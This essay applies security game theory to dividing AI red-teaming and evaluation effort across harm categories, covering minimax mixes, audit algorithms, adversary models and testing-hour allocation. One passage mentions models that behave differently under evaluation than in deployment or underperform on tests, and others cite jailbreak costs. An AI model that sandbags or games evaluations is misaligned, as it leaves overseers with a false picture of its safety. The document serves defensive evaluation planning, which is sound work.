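For longer lists, Emadi and Bhattacharya derive the possible forms of the optimum, starting with the adversary's problem. Given the adversary's attack probabilities, the developer covers the B categories with the largest products aφ. If the list has m categories, the expected loss is the sum of the remaining m − B products, which the adversary tries to maximize.

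In the best plan, a group of the most harmful categories all have the same product, which is the largest of any category. Let n be the number of categories in this group and S the sum of 1/φ over them. Spreading one unit of attack probability over the group in proportion to 1/φ adds (n − B)/S to the loss, which is the formula for v from the previous section. Placing that unit on a category below the group adds that category's harm weight.

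The adversary therefore exploits the lower category for certain if its weight is above (n − B)/S. If the weight is below, the adversary prefers the group and turns to the lower category only when one of the group's attack probabilities has reached 1, so the group can't take any more. In the example, the group A, B and C yields 2.353 per unit and D yields 2, so D gets only what is left over.

This leaves three main shapes. In the table, φ* is the smallest harm weight in the group, and r is the number of categories below the group that the adversary also exploits.

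| Adversary's plan | Expected loss | Feasibility test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits only the group | k(n − B)/S | φ*S ≥ k |
| Exploits the next r categories for certain and spreads k − r attacks over the group | Weights of the r categories, plus (k − r)(n − B)/S | φ*S ≥ k − r; (k − r)/S is above the largest of the r weights; the smallest of them is above (n − B)/S |
| Exploits the group's least harmful member and the next r − 1 categories for certain, and one more with leftover probability δ = k − r + 1 − φ*S | (n − B)φ*, plus the weights of the r − 1 categories, plus δ times the weight of the last | δ is above 0 and at most 1; the last weight is at most (n − B)/S |

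The tests check that no attack probability exceeds 1 and that the group has the largest products. A separate formula covers an adversary who exploits so many categories that the developer's best plan is fixed, as with k = 5 above. The adversary could carry out each plan that passes its test, and the adversary's best plan is among them, so the value of the game is the largest loss on the list.

When the adversary exploits two categories in the example, two candidates pass. The group A, B and C alone has φ*S = 5 × 0.425 = 2.125, which is at least 2, and gives a loss of 4.706. The group A to D with a leftover of 0.15 on E also passes, but gives a lower loss of 4.15. When the adversary exploits three categories, the group A, B and C alone fails because 2.125 is less than 3. The only candidate that passes is that group with a leftover of 3 − 1 + 1 − 2.125 = 0.875 on D, which gives a loss of 1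 × 5 + 0.875 × 2 = 6.75.

The paper derives matching formulas for the developer's coverages. In one kind of optimal mix, all covered categories have the same residual harm, as they do here for one or two exploited categories. In the other kind, their residual harm equals the weight of some uncovered category, except that the least harmful covered category may have more. The mix for three exploited categories is of this second kind, with A and B level with D at 2 and C at 2.75. The formula again gives 0.55 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 6.75. The range of k printed with the formula is one too small and would exclude this case, which matters to anyone programming it.

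### Searching the shapes in linear time

With 100 categories, there are thousands of combinations of n and r. Emadi and Bhattacharya arrange them in a grid and show that most need no test. For plans in which the adversary is certain to exploit the extra categories, a failed test rules out either the rest of its row or the rest of its column. The search can therefore move through the grid one step at a time, across or down, without backtracking. For plans with a leftover, δ must lie between 0 and 1, which leaves at most one possible r for each group.

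The total work grows in proportion to the number of categories, m. No method could improve on that rate, because any method has to read every harm weight at least once. The linear rate assumes the list is already sorted by harm weight, and sorting takes time proportional to m log m. Emadi and Bhattacharya's 2019 algorithm for this game took quadratic time. Their linear-time algorithm was inspired by a 2003 result by Ogryczak and Tamir, who showed how to minimise a sum of the k largest functions in linear time.

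They call the result a "semi-closed form" solution. A closed form would give the value of the game as a single expression in the harm weights, B and k. Here each candidate has its own expression, and the developer has to run the tests to find out which one applies. The formula for v in the previous section had the same limitation.

### The earlier quadratic method

*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gave the first efficient algorithm for several simultaneous attacks. The algorithm starts with a defender who has no resources, where the equilibrium is obvious, then gradually adds resources while keeping both sides' strategies in equilibrium. It takes five steps on the example with three exploited categories.

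| Step | Coverage of A, B, C | Attack probability of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Start with no budget | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Cover A until its residual harm equals D's weight of 2 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Shift attacks from A to D until extra coverage is worth as much in B as in A | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 1, 1, 0.2 |
| Cover B until its residual harm is also 2 | 0.8, 0.75, 0 | 0.8, 1, 1, 0.2 |
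| Shift attacks from A and B to D until extra coverage is worth as much in C | 0.8, 0.75, 0 | 0.5, 0.625, 1, 0.875 |
| Spend the remaining 0.45 on C | 0.8, 0.75, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.625, 1, 0.875 |

The last row agrees with the mix and the attack probabilities found above. In this mix, the developer spends on the worst category until D would be just as attractive to the adversary, then on the next worst, and so on until the budget runs out.

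Korzhyk's doctoral dissertation, *Security Games* (2013), gives the full algorithm and proves a limit on its running time. Each target passes through seven states, from untouched to done, and never moves backwards. Every phase except the last advances at least one target, so there are at most six phases per target. A phase may have to examine every target, which makes the total time quadratic in the number of targets. For a red team with 40,000 combinations, that could mean 240,000 phases, each checking up to 40,000 combinations. In tests on random games with up to about 300 targets and between 10 and 70 resources on each side, the program finished in under a second.

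The linear method is faster on a long list, but it requires a zero-sum game and perfect protection, while the 2011 algorithm requires neither.

### Payoffs that are not zero-sum

When the adversary exploits several categories and its gains differ from the developer's losses, the plan that most reduces the adversary's gains may not be the one that most reduces the developer's losses. Korzhyk gives an example with two targets, where the defender can cover only one and the attacker can strike both, and will do so whatever the defender does. The defender should therefore cover the target where protection most reduces its own losses, but a minimax plan based on the attacker's gains would cover the target where protection most reduces those gains.

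*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a condition that removes this conflict. The paper studies sensors that detect intruders on their way to targets in a network. At each target, detection raises the defender's payoff by one amount and lowers the attacker's by another. If the ratio of these two amounts is the same at every target, the defender's payoff plus a fixed multiple of the attacker's depends only on which targets the attacker chooses. The defender then maximizes its own payoff exactly when it minimizes the attacker's, even though the game is not zero-sum.

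The condition would hold for an AI developer if every failure cost it, say, three times what the adversary gained. It would fail if leaked customer records did the developer enormous damage but were worth little to the thief, while fraud cost the developer about as much as the fraudster made.

Clanin and Bhattacharya give a general account of what an equilibrium can look like without this condition. They sort categories by how often each side chooses them. In the example with three exploited categories, the result is this:

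| | Adversary never exploits it | Sometimes exploits it | Always exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer never covers it | E | D | |
| Sometimes covers it | | A, B | C |
| Always covers it | | | |

Two equilibrium conditions restrict the grid. All categories that the adversary exploits only sometimes must give it the same expected payoff, or it would shift its attacks. All categories that the developer covers only sometimes must offer the same benefit from extra coverage, or the developer would shift its testing. In the centre of the grid, both sides can adjust their probabilities to meet these conditions. But the developer never covers D, so D's payoff to the adversary is fixed, and it can equal the common payoff only by coincidence or because it determines the common payoff. If all payoffs are distinct, D's cell can hold at most one category.

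By the same reasoning, C's cell can hold at most one category, and so can the cell for categories that the adversary sometimes exploits and the developer always covers. This second cell and D's can't both be occupied, which leaves three cases (only D's is occupied, only the second cell is, or neither is). C's cell may be occupied or empty in each case, so there are six types of equilibrium.

In a seventh type, the developer completely covers every category the adversary exploits and puts the rest of its budget on categories the adversary ignores. This can happen only if the developer covers more categories than the adversary exploits.

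If coverage is fully protective, only five types remain. The type with spare coverage disappears because an adversary who gained nothing from completely covered categories would switch to an open one. The type in which C's cell and the always-covered cell are both occupied also disappears.

An algorithm based on these types guesses three numbers: how many categories both sides ignore, how many the adversary always exploits and the developer never covers, and how many the adversary always exploits and the developer always covers. For each guess and each type, the order of the payoffs determines which cell each category goes into, and formulas then give the probabilities. The algorithm keeps a guess if the result satisfies the equilibrium conditions.

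Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of categories, O(m³). If coverage is fully protective, the algorithm doesn't have to try different values for the third number, and the time falls to O(m²). If the game is also zero-sum, the search is linear again, which matches the 2020 result. Clanin and Bhattacharya present their algorithm as more intuitive than earlier ones, not as faster. In the general case, the 2011 method has the better running-time guarantee.

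The type also determines whether the developer has a choice of mix. Three of the first six types, including the one in the grid above, have a unique equilibrium. The other three have a continuous range of equilibria. In two of these, only the attack probabilities vary. In the third, where C's cell is occupied and both D's cell and the always-covered cell are empty, the coverages can vary. Korzhyk proves that any equilibrium strategy of one side is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the developer can pick whichever of these mixes is easiest to carry out.

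There are seven types only if all payoffs are distinct. Ties allow two more, in which D's cell and the always-covered cell are both occupied, and Clanin and Bhattacharya explain how to extend the algorithm to include them. A red team that scores harm from 1 to 10 would have many ties and would need the extended version. Clanin and Bhattacharya also show that every game, even one whose payoffs aren't additive, has a unique nearest additive game.

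All of these methods find equilibria in which the two sides choose at the same time. If the developer must commit first and the game is not zero-sum, finding the best mix against several attacks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

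## Who the adversary is, what it wants and what it can see

The minimax allocation limits the developer's expected loss whatever the adversary wants. But some adversaries would leave the most harmful categories alone even if nobody tested them. A developer who knew it faced one could spend its budget elsewhere and lose less, but it would give up that guarantee. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the developer knows the adversary's aims, how carefully the adversary chooses, and how much of the plan the adversary can see.

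### Malicious users, paid testers and the model itself

A malicious user's gain rarely equals the developer's loss. A scammer who wants help writing fraudulent messages has little use for a nerve gas recipe, although the recipe could do far more damage. Attacks also take work. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses separate figures for the attacker's daily earnings from a working exploit, the attacker's cost of searching for one, and the defender's daily loss from a compromise. If searching costs more than it is likely to earn, the attacker stays away. In the zero-sum game, the adversary always attacks because every loss to the developer counts as its gain.

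Outside testers and bounty hunters earn money for the failures they report. Suppose two categories have harm weights of 10 and 4, and a failure in the more harmful one takes three times as long to find. If every finding pays the same, a tester earns three times as much per hour in the less harmful category. Paying in proportion to harm still favors that category, because three hours of work earns 12 units there and 10 in the more harmful one. For hourly earnings to be proportional to harm, a finding in the more harmful category would have to pay 7.5 times as much as one in the other.

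A tester who reports a failure helps the developer fix it, so testers aren't adversaries in the game. But if the developer treated their reports as a forecast of real attacks, it would put its coverage in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues describe learning attackers' choices from limited records, such as jailbreak logs and red-team traces, as an open problem.

A model can also fail without anyone attacking it. Kim and colleagues allow for this by letting the adversary represent uncertainty about where failures occur. The minimax mix is then chosen for the worst case, which is too pessimistic if the developer knows roughly how often each failure happens.

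A model that behaves strategically is a harder case, and its aims need not be the exact opposite of the developer's. Kim and colleagues cite research on models that behave differently under evaluation than in deployment, or that underperform on tests. Such a model could make a category look safe when it isn't. The developer would then have less coverage than it thinks, and a different allocation wouldn't fix that.

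### A mix tuned to one adversary

Suppose there are two categories, F and G, and the developer has one unit of coverage to divide between them. Its harm weights are 10 for F and 4 for G. The adversary is a scammer who values an open F at 1 and an open G at 3. Let c be the coverage of F, so G's coverage is 1 − c.

A developer who ignores the scammer's aims sets 10(1 − c) equal to 4c, which gives the minimax mix of 0.714 for F and 0.286 for G. The expected loss is then 2.86 whichever category the adversary exploits.

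The scammer expects to gain 1 − c from attacking F and 3c from attacking G, so it prefers G whenever c is above 0.25. The developer loses 4c when the scammer attacks G, so it does best with c just above 0.25, as low as c can go while the scammer still prefers G. The developer's expected loss then falls to about 1.

This plan leaves F open almost three quarters of the time. If the developer has misjudged the adversary and it wants what F offers, the expected loss is 7.5. The tuned mix does better on average only if the chance of such a mistake is below 29%. A developer with years of fraud records might be that sure about its scammers, but this confidence would be hard to reach about everyone who will ever use a new model.

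### Whether to publish the probabilities

In the zero-sum game, the minimax guarantee holds even against an adversary who has read the audit mix, so the developer loses nothing by publishing it. The developer only has to keep the random draw from that mix secret, and there is no draw if it splits its effort across the categories instead.

In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) argue for openness, citing the computer security principle that a mechanism should protect even when everybody knows how it works. Publishing the minimax mix may still reveal information that the game doesn't account for. Coverage in the mix is 1 − v/φ, so a reader can work out which failures the developer considers worst, and by what ratio.

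When the adversary's aims differ from the developer's, publishing the mix can even help the developer. The scammer then avoids F because it knows that G is slightly more profitable. If the scammer can't see the mix, the two sides in effect choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy. The developer still covers F with probability 0.25, which makes the two categories equally attractive to the scammer. But the scammer now exploits F 29% of the time, and the developer's expected loss is back at 2.86. Committing in public lowers that loss by 1.86, although the mix hardly changes.

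Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, any mix that is optimal for a defender who commits first is also a Nash strategy. The defender can therefore use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The result requires that coverage help the defender and hurt the attacker, and that the attacker strike only one target. It also requires that a guard who can cover a group of targets can cover any subset of it, a condition the paper calls SSAS ("subsets of schedules are schedules").

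The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the committed mix gave the attacker more than the lowest payoff the defender could hold it to. The defender could then switch to a mix close to the one that achieves this minimum, trimming coverage slightly, as SSAS allows, so that the attacker still prefers the same targets. Each of those targets would have more coverage than before, so the defender would do better, and the original mix can't have been optimal.

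A red team meets this condition if each tester covers one category at a time. If the testers are also interchangeable, the mix is unique as long as attacking a covered category never gives the attacker exactly its equilibrium payoff. In the example, the scammer gets 0 from attacking a covered category and 0.75 in equilibrium, so the mix is unique.

Air marshals don't meet the condition, because they fly whole tours. A marshal could travel as a civilian on one leg, but would have to commit to not intervening if that flight were hijacked. Similarly, a developer whose test suite exposes failures in two categories would have to leave those in one category unfixed on purpose. Failing the condition seems to matter little in practice. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each setting they tried. With one attack and no SSAS, the committed mix failed to be a Nash strategy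 in fewer than 6% of games.

### Several attacks at once

The agreement often fails to hold when the adversary exploits several categories and the game isn't zero-sum. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender has one resource and the attacker strikes two of three targets. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is open and 10 if it is covered, as might happen when most of the damage comes from publicity. For each of the other two, the defender loses 3 if it is open and nothing if it is covered. The attacker gains 3 from the first target if it is open and 1 if it is covered, and gains 2 from each of the others if it is open and nothing if it is covered.

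| | Coverage of the three targets | Targets attacked | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender commits and the attacker observes | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Second and third | 5 |
| Both sides choose at once | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | First, and one of the others | 12.5 |

Covering the first target hardly reduces the damage from an attack on it, but it deters an attacker who can see the coverage. An attacker who isn't looking won't be deterred, so the resource does more good on the other two targets. The defender therefore has to guess whether the attacker is watching, though a wrong guess can add little to the loss. If the defender uses the first mix and the attacker behaves as in the second row, the loss is 12.83, slightly above 12.5.

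The commitment problem also becomes NP-hard when the adversary can make several attacks, as the previous section noted. With a single attack, the developer can solve one linear program for each category it might steer the adversary towards, and keep the best result. With several attacks, this method needs a program for each possible set of categories. If the adversary exploits 10 categories out of 40, there are about 848 million sets. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, not just from this method. The zero-sum game does not have this difficulty.

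### Adversaries who make mistakes

The tuned mix also relies on the scammer noticing that G is very slightly better than F. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) replaces this perfect attacker with one that follows quantal response, a standard model of noisy choice. The attacker picks each target with probability proportional to exp(λU), where U is its expected gain there. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best target.

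They prove that when targets tie for the attacker, the usual analysis overstates the defender's safety. That analysis assumes the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, whereas a slightly noisy attacker spreads its attacks over all the tied targets. In the scammer example, coverage of 0.25 makes F and G tie, so the scammer picks each half the time and the developer loses either 7.5 or 1, an average of 4.25.

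Planning for some noise is cheap insurance. The table compares three mixes, with λ = 5 for the noisy scammer.

| Coverage of F | Loss to a perfect scammer | Loss to a noisy scammer | Loss if the adversary wants F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 0.25 | 1 | 4.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.41 | 1.64 | 1.81 | 5.9 |
| 0.714 (minimax) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The middle mix is close to the best available against the noisy scammer, who chooses F only 4% of the time when facing it. It protects well against small errors in the adversary's choices, but poorly if we are wrong about its aims. Only the minimax mix requires no assumption about the adversary's errors or aims.

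A confused adversary can also be harder to plan against than a perfect one. With the best mix for each case, the developer loses 2 to a scammer who chooses at random, about 2.7 to one at λ = 1, 1.8 to one at λ = 5 and close to 1 to a perfect one. Rahman and colleagues find the same pattern in games about placing decoys in computer networks. Plans that allowed for noise beat the standard ones in all 144 scenarios where the defender had a wrong estimate of the attacker's rationality. The attackers were simulated, and the games contained many ties.

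Experiments with people also suggest that attackers don't choose optimally. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Pita and others, in which human players attacked after a limited number of observations of the defender. The most successful defence assumed that people have an anchoring bias, a tendency to treat all of the defender's options as equally likely until they see good evidence otherwise. In the five-category example, an adversary who treated the developer's options as equally likely would always exploit A, the most harmful category. A developer who was sure of that could cover A completely and lose nothing, while the minimax mix would lose 2.35.

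Later work used quantal response to predict such behaviour. Rahman and colleagues trace its use from PROTECT, a patrol-planning system and the first field application, to further experiments with human subjects. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes an algorithm called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from its best choice, without modelling the attacker's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues note that MATCH can outperform quantal response methods when the estimate of the attacker's rationality is poor.

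These findings may not carry over to attacks on AI systems. Pita's players had few observations, whereas an attacker can send a released model thousands of prompts and see which ones work.

### Evidence from airports and air marshals

The best-known deployments of security games are ARMOR and IRIS. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR for checkpoints and dog patrols since August 2007, and the Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS in a pilot in October 2009. Both can handle several types of attacker with different aims, weighting each type by its probability.

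Nobody tested either system in a controlled field study. Jain, Tsai and colleagues explain in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (2010) that a trial would have to alternate between old and new schedules for months while passenger numbers, the economy and adversaries' behaviour stayed the same. Switching schedules would also change what attackers saw, and so how they behaved.

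The field data are therefore before-and-after counts. Checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, and total violations also rose substantially. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions, because the number of checkpoints varied over the period. The counts also measure people caught with drugs or guns, while the police were trying to prevent terrorist attacks, which are too rare to count this way.

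In simulations of four games based on the airport's data, three dog units on optimised schedules earned the defender an average reward of 1.11, while six units placed uniformly at random earned −1.47. In simulations with hypothetical payoffs and real flight data from the largest region tested, scheduling marshals uniformly earned 81% of the reward from optimised schedules. The simulated attackers always chose their best response, so these results show how much optimisation helps if attackers behave as the model assumes.

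Officers had tried to vary the old checkpoint schedules, but they never put a checkpoint in the same place two days running. A simulated attacker with simple pattern recognition could exploit this, and the weakness doesn't depend on fine details of the model. A red team that always moves on to whatever it didn't test last time would be predictable in the same way.

Jain and colleagues consider the agencies' continued use of the systems perhaps the most conclusive evidence. The airport police chose not to modify ARMOR's schedules, and senior officers praised it publicly. The air marshals ran their own evaluation before starting the pilot but didn't disclose the details. Kim and colleagues, citing later studies, say security games have saved the US government over $100 million. The deployments show that agencies can run randomised plans and that experts like them, but they give little direct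 evidence that the plans prevented attacks.

### A proposal for AI evaluators

Kim and colleagues propose using the same kind of game to assign people and software to evaluate language models. They translate the parts of the game as follows.

| Security game | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Defender | The organisation that audits the model |
| Targets | Task domains such as coding, medicine and law |
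| Resources | Human experts, weaker language models and teams of agents |
| Payoffs | The risk in each domain and how far reviewers can reduce it |
| Attacker | Someone who exploits thinly monitored domains, or uncertainty about where failures occur |
| Mixed strategy | A randomised assignment of reviewers to domains |

The game determines only where the reviewers go. Once assigned, they use red-teaming and jailbreaking to test the model in their domain. Medicine might receive more reviewers than coding even if the model makes fewer medical errors, because each medical error could do more harm. Kim and colleagues suggest repeating the assignment throughout deployment.

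The paper contains no experiments and lists several unsolved problems. The payoffs should reflect rare disasters, which are much harder to estimate than average error rates. Models and adversaries keep changing, so the payoffs do too. Human experts, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework describes them all as resources in one game. The algorithms in the previous two sections assume that these problems are solved.

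The paper assumes that the attacker observes the defender's strategy, and defends this strong assumption as cautious. In a related proposal for checking human feedback used in training, it says that attackers can often learn part of an auditing policy, such as whose work auditors tend to recheck. A policy that is robust to such leaks should also hold up when attackers know less. This reasoning is sound for the minimax mix, but a tuned mix can depend on the attacker seeing it, as the scammer example shows.

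### Adding punishment

In the games so far, an adversary who tries a covered category gains nothing but faces no punishment. Blocki and colleagues study audits in which the defender also sets a punishment. Their main example is a hospital checking whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission. The hospital chooses the probability of auditing each target and a fine, x, for anyone it catches. A high fine can do harm even when nobody has to pay it, for example by making staff fearful. The model counts this harm as a loss of ax to the defender, where a is the loss per unit of fine.

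Suppose the developer in the scammer example can also punish, at a cost of 0.4 per unit, and the scammer can choose not to attack. Without punishment, the developer's total cost is about 1. A fine of 1 raises it to 1.73. The developer covers G more often than F, so the fine makes G less attractive relative to F. To keep the scammer away from F, the developer has to raise F's coverage to a third, which brings the loss to 1.33, and the fine adds 0.4. But with a fine just over 1.73 and coverage of 0.366 for F, neither category is worth attacking, so the scammer doesn't attack. The developer's total cost is then 0.69, all of it from the fine.

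The total cost thus rises with the fine and then drops sharply, so a search that raised the fine step by step and stopped when the cost went up would miss the best answer. Blocki and colleagues describe the general difficulty: the problem is a linear program when the fine is fixed, but choosing the fine and the audit probabilities together multiplies two unknowns and makes it non-convex. Their algorithm comes as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time, although the bound on its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of targets. Their model has one auditor and one fine. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends it to several auditors and a separate punishment for each target.

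A developer could use audits to keep paid testers honest. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study people who may misreport private information for a larger payment. Suppose a bounty programme pays 10 for a severe failure and 2 for a minor one, and a tester caught exaggerating forfeits the payment. If the developer checks each claim of a severe failure with probability p, reporting a minor failure as severe earns 10(1 − p) on average. An honest report earns 2, so exaggerating pays more unless the developer checks at least 80% of these claims. If a tester who is caught must also pay a fine of 10, checking 40% is enough.

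Das and colleagues assume that people with several equally good options choose the one worst for the auditor. Under this assumption, an exactly optimal policy may not exist, for the same reason that the developer in the scammer example has to stay just over 0.25.

Punishment is harder to use against malicious users. Red-teaming before release finds failures without identifying anyone who would exploit them, so the developer needs monitoring during deployment to know whom to ban or report. Majumdar and Chavan show that speed can deter attackers without any punishment. In their model, an attacker and a defender race to find a vulnerability, and the defender repairs it after a successful attack. The attacker stays away if

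mμ ≥ vr/c_A,

where m is the rate at which the defender finds vulnerabilities and μ is the rate at which it repairs them after an attack. On the other side, v is what an exploit earns the attacker per day, r is how fast a unit of effort finds one, and c_A is what that unit costs.

For example, if v is $200, r is 0.01 per day and c_A is $100, the threshold is 0.02. A developer who takes ten days on average to find a vulnerability and five to repair it just reaches the threshold, since 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If repairs take ten days, the product is only 0.01 and the attacker wins the race 29% of the time.

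The developer's loss doesn't appear in the condition. It matters only for deciding whether deterrence is worthwhile, and in the model a developer sometimes does better by accepting some attacks. If repair speed is fixed, attackers try to keep up with improving discovery by increasing their effort until the discovery rate reaches a quarter of the level that deters them. Their chance of success falls throughout, so a developer who sees more attempted attacks may still be safer than before.

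## Turning hours of testing into coverage

So far the developer has bought coverage in whole units, as if a category were either tested or not. A real red team spends hours. Each hour raises the chance of finding a failure, and a finding protects nobody until engineers have fixed it. The coverage of a category is therefore a product of three probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier steps succeeded:

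c = P(testers find the failure) × P(the fix holds) × P(no equivalent failure remains).

An equivalent failure is another route to the same harm. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, coverage is their product, only about 0.65, even though the testers nearly always find something.

### Finding a failure and fixing it

One organisation may be responsible for finding failures and another for fixing them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, that got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips after about six hours. The team reports the problems it finds, but only the company can repair its model.

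Retesting with the prompt that worked shows whether the fix holds, but not whether an equivalent failure remains. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems that search for software bugs, where reproducing a known bug is a useful regression test, but knowing the bug makes the search easier. A developer that only replays old attacks will overestimate its test coverage.

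There can be many equivalent failures. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) tracked AI agents looking for security holes in test applications and found that, on average, genuine findings grew roughly linearly throughout each run. An agent that is still finding new holes at the same pace when its time runs out has probably missed others. In one run, genuine findings levelled off while false alarms kept increasing, so a raw count of reports would have hidden the slowdown.

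### How the chance of a miss falls with effort

We assume for now that fixes are perfect. The developer then needs to know how the chance of finding a failure grows with the hours spent looking for it. The usual assumption comes from search theory, which Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, traces to Koopman's 1946 book *Search and Screening*. That book grew out of the US Navy's operations against German U-boats.

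Suppose testers find the failure at a rate of λ per hour, however long they have already looked. The probability that they still haven't found it after b hours is exp(−λb). At λ = 0.02, the failure takes 50 hours to find on average. The testers have an even chance of finding it within 35 hours and a 90% chance within 115.

A constant rate means that the testers learn nothing from where they have already looked. Iida, Hohzaki and Sato (1994) explicitly make this assumption in *Hide-and-Search Game with the Risk Criterion* and describe it as random search. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered it fairly realistic for many military uses but seriously flawed for others, and extended Koopman's theory to cases where it does not hold.

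### Dividing the hours

The residual harm of a category after b hours is φ exp(−λb). As in the basic game, the best plan leaves every tested category with the same residual harm, v. Setting φ exp(−λb) = v gives

b = ln(φ/v)/λ.

If the developer has T hours in total, the values of b over the active set must add up to T. Solving for v gives

ln v = (Σ(ln φ)/λ − T) / Σ(1/λ).

The procedure for finding the active set also works here. With 100 hours and λ = 0.02 in every category, starting with all five in the set gives v = 2.55, which rules out D and E. Repeating the calculation with A, B and C gives v = 3.78, which is below all three of their weights. The table shows this plan and the plan for a case in which C is four times harder to test (λ = 0.005).

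| Category | Harm weight | Hours, equal difficulty | Coverage | Hours, C harder to test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 48.6 | 0.62 | 41.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 8 | 37.4 | 0.53 | 30.5 | 0.46 |
| C | 5 | 13.9 | 0.24 | 27.9 | 0.13 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest residual harm | | 3.78 | | 4.35 | |

When the categories are equally hard to test, A gets 35 more hours than C because its failures do twice the harm, and 35 hours of testing halves the chance of a miss. When C becomes harder to test, it gets twice as many hours but about half the coverage, which leaves fewer hours for A and B.

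No budget removes all the risk here, whereas five units did in the basic game. D joins the active set at 196 hours and E at 334, when the largest residual harm has fallen to 1. Each further halving of that harm takes 173 hours.

Differences in difficulty can be much larger than fourfold. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, a ratio of 30. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, for certain kinds of request, expert effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. For two of them, the testers found no universal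 jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

With gaps this wide, the minimax rule can produce odd allocations. If A is ten times harder to test than the other categories (λ = 0.002), bringing its residual harm down to 8, level with B, would take 112 hours, so the rule assigns all 100 available hours to A. This leaves residual harms of 8.19 in A and 8 in B, although the same 100 hours would have cut B to about 1.1. That reduction doesn't count under the rule, which minimizes only the largest residual harm. One remedy is to reconsider A's harm weight. If experts need weeks to break a safeguard, many adversaries will give up, and the expected loss from leaving A untested may be well below 10.

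### When fixes are unreliable

Let q be the probability that a failure, once found, stays fixed and has no equivalent. Coverage is then q(1 − exp(−λb)), which never exceeds q. Search theorists have studied the same formula: in Garnaev (2000), in *Allocation Games*, each hiding place has its own ceiling on how likely even an unlimited search is to succeed. The hours for a category become

b = (1/λ) ln[q / (v/φ − (1 − q))],

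as long as v is above φ(1 − q), the harm that no amount of testing removes.

With the fix probabilities from the start of this section, q is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The 100 hours then split into 60.9 for A, 38.1 for B and 1.0 for C, and the largest residual harm rises from 3.78 to 4.93. A needs more hours because over a quarter of its findings don't lead to a successful fix. Even with unlimited testing, A's residual harm would stay above 2.8.

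Raising q to 0.9 would reduce the largest residual harm to 4.18. With q still at 0.72, the developer would need about 150 hours of testing to get the same result. In this example, better repairs therefore have the same effect as about 50 extra hours of testing, or half the original budget.

### Why the plan no longer needs a lottery

In the basic game the developer had to randomise, since any fixed pair of categories left an obvious gap. When hours can be divided, randomising is unnecessary. The curve exp(−λb) is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening, so the hours a category gains in a lucky draw reduce harm by less than the hours it loses in an unlucky draw increase it. If the developer tosses a coin to decide whether A gets 97.2 hours or none, A averages the same 48.6 hours as in the fixed plan, but its expected residual harm is 5.72 instead of 3.78.

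The argument works for any lottery. A fixed plan that gives each category its average hours under the lottery stays within the budget. By convexity, it doesn't raise any category's expected loss, so it can't raise the worst expected loss either.

Iida and colleagues prove a similar result for a game in which a target hides in one of several boxes and a searcher divides its effort among them. The searcher has exactly one optimal strategy, and it involves no randomness. But the searcher puts less effort into the boxes with the highest rewards, because the target loses only when it is found and so prefers boxes where it would lose less. In the red-teaming game, the loss comes from failures nobody found, so the categories with the highest harm weights get the most hours.

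The fixed plan has no random draw to keep secret, so the developer can publish its hours, but it still has to keep the results secret. Testing under this plan leaves A open 38% of the time, B 47% and C 76%. An adversary who knows only the plan can cause an expected loss of 3.78. If the results in different categories are independent, one who can find out which categories are still open before choosing can cause an expected loss of 7.53. Anyone can probe a released model, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth for a patient attacker.

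Randomising becomes useful again when testing yields nothing until the team has put in a minimum effort. Testing an agent might first require building a working copy of a company's software, and testing for biological misuse might require hiring a specialist. For example, a developer might have 100 hours to divide between two categories, each with a harm weight of 10 and each needing 50 hours of preparation before the exponential law applies at λ = 0.02. Every fixed split leaves at least one category with no useful testing, so the expected loss is 10 if the adversary exploits that category. If the developer instead tosses a coin and gives all 100 hours to one category, the chosen category still has a 37% chance of a miss, but the expected loss falls to 6.84 whichever category the adversary exploits. The draw has to stay secret, as in the basic game, which is the extreme case where testing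 has no effect until it is complete and is then fully effective.

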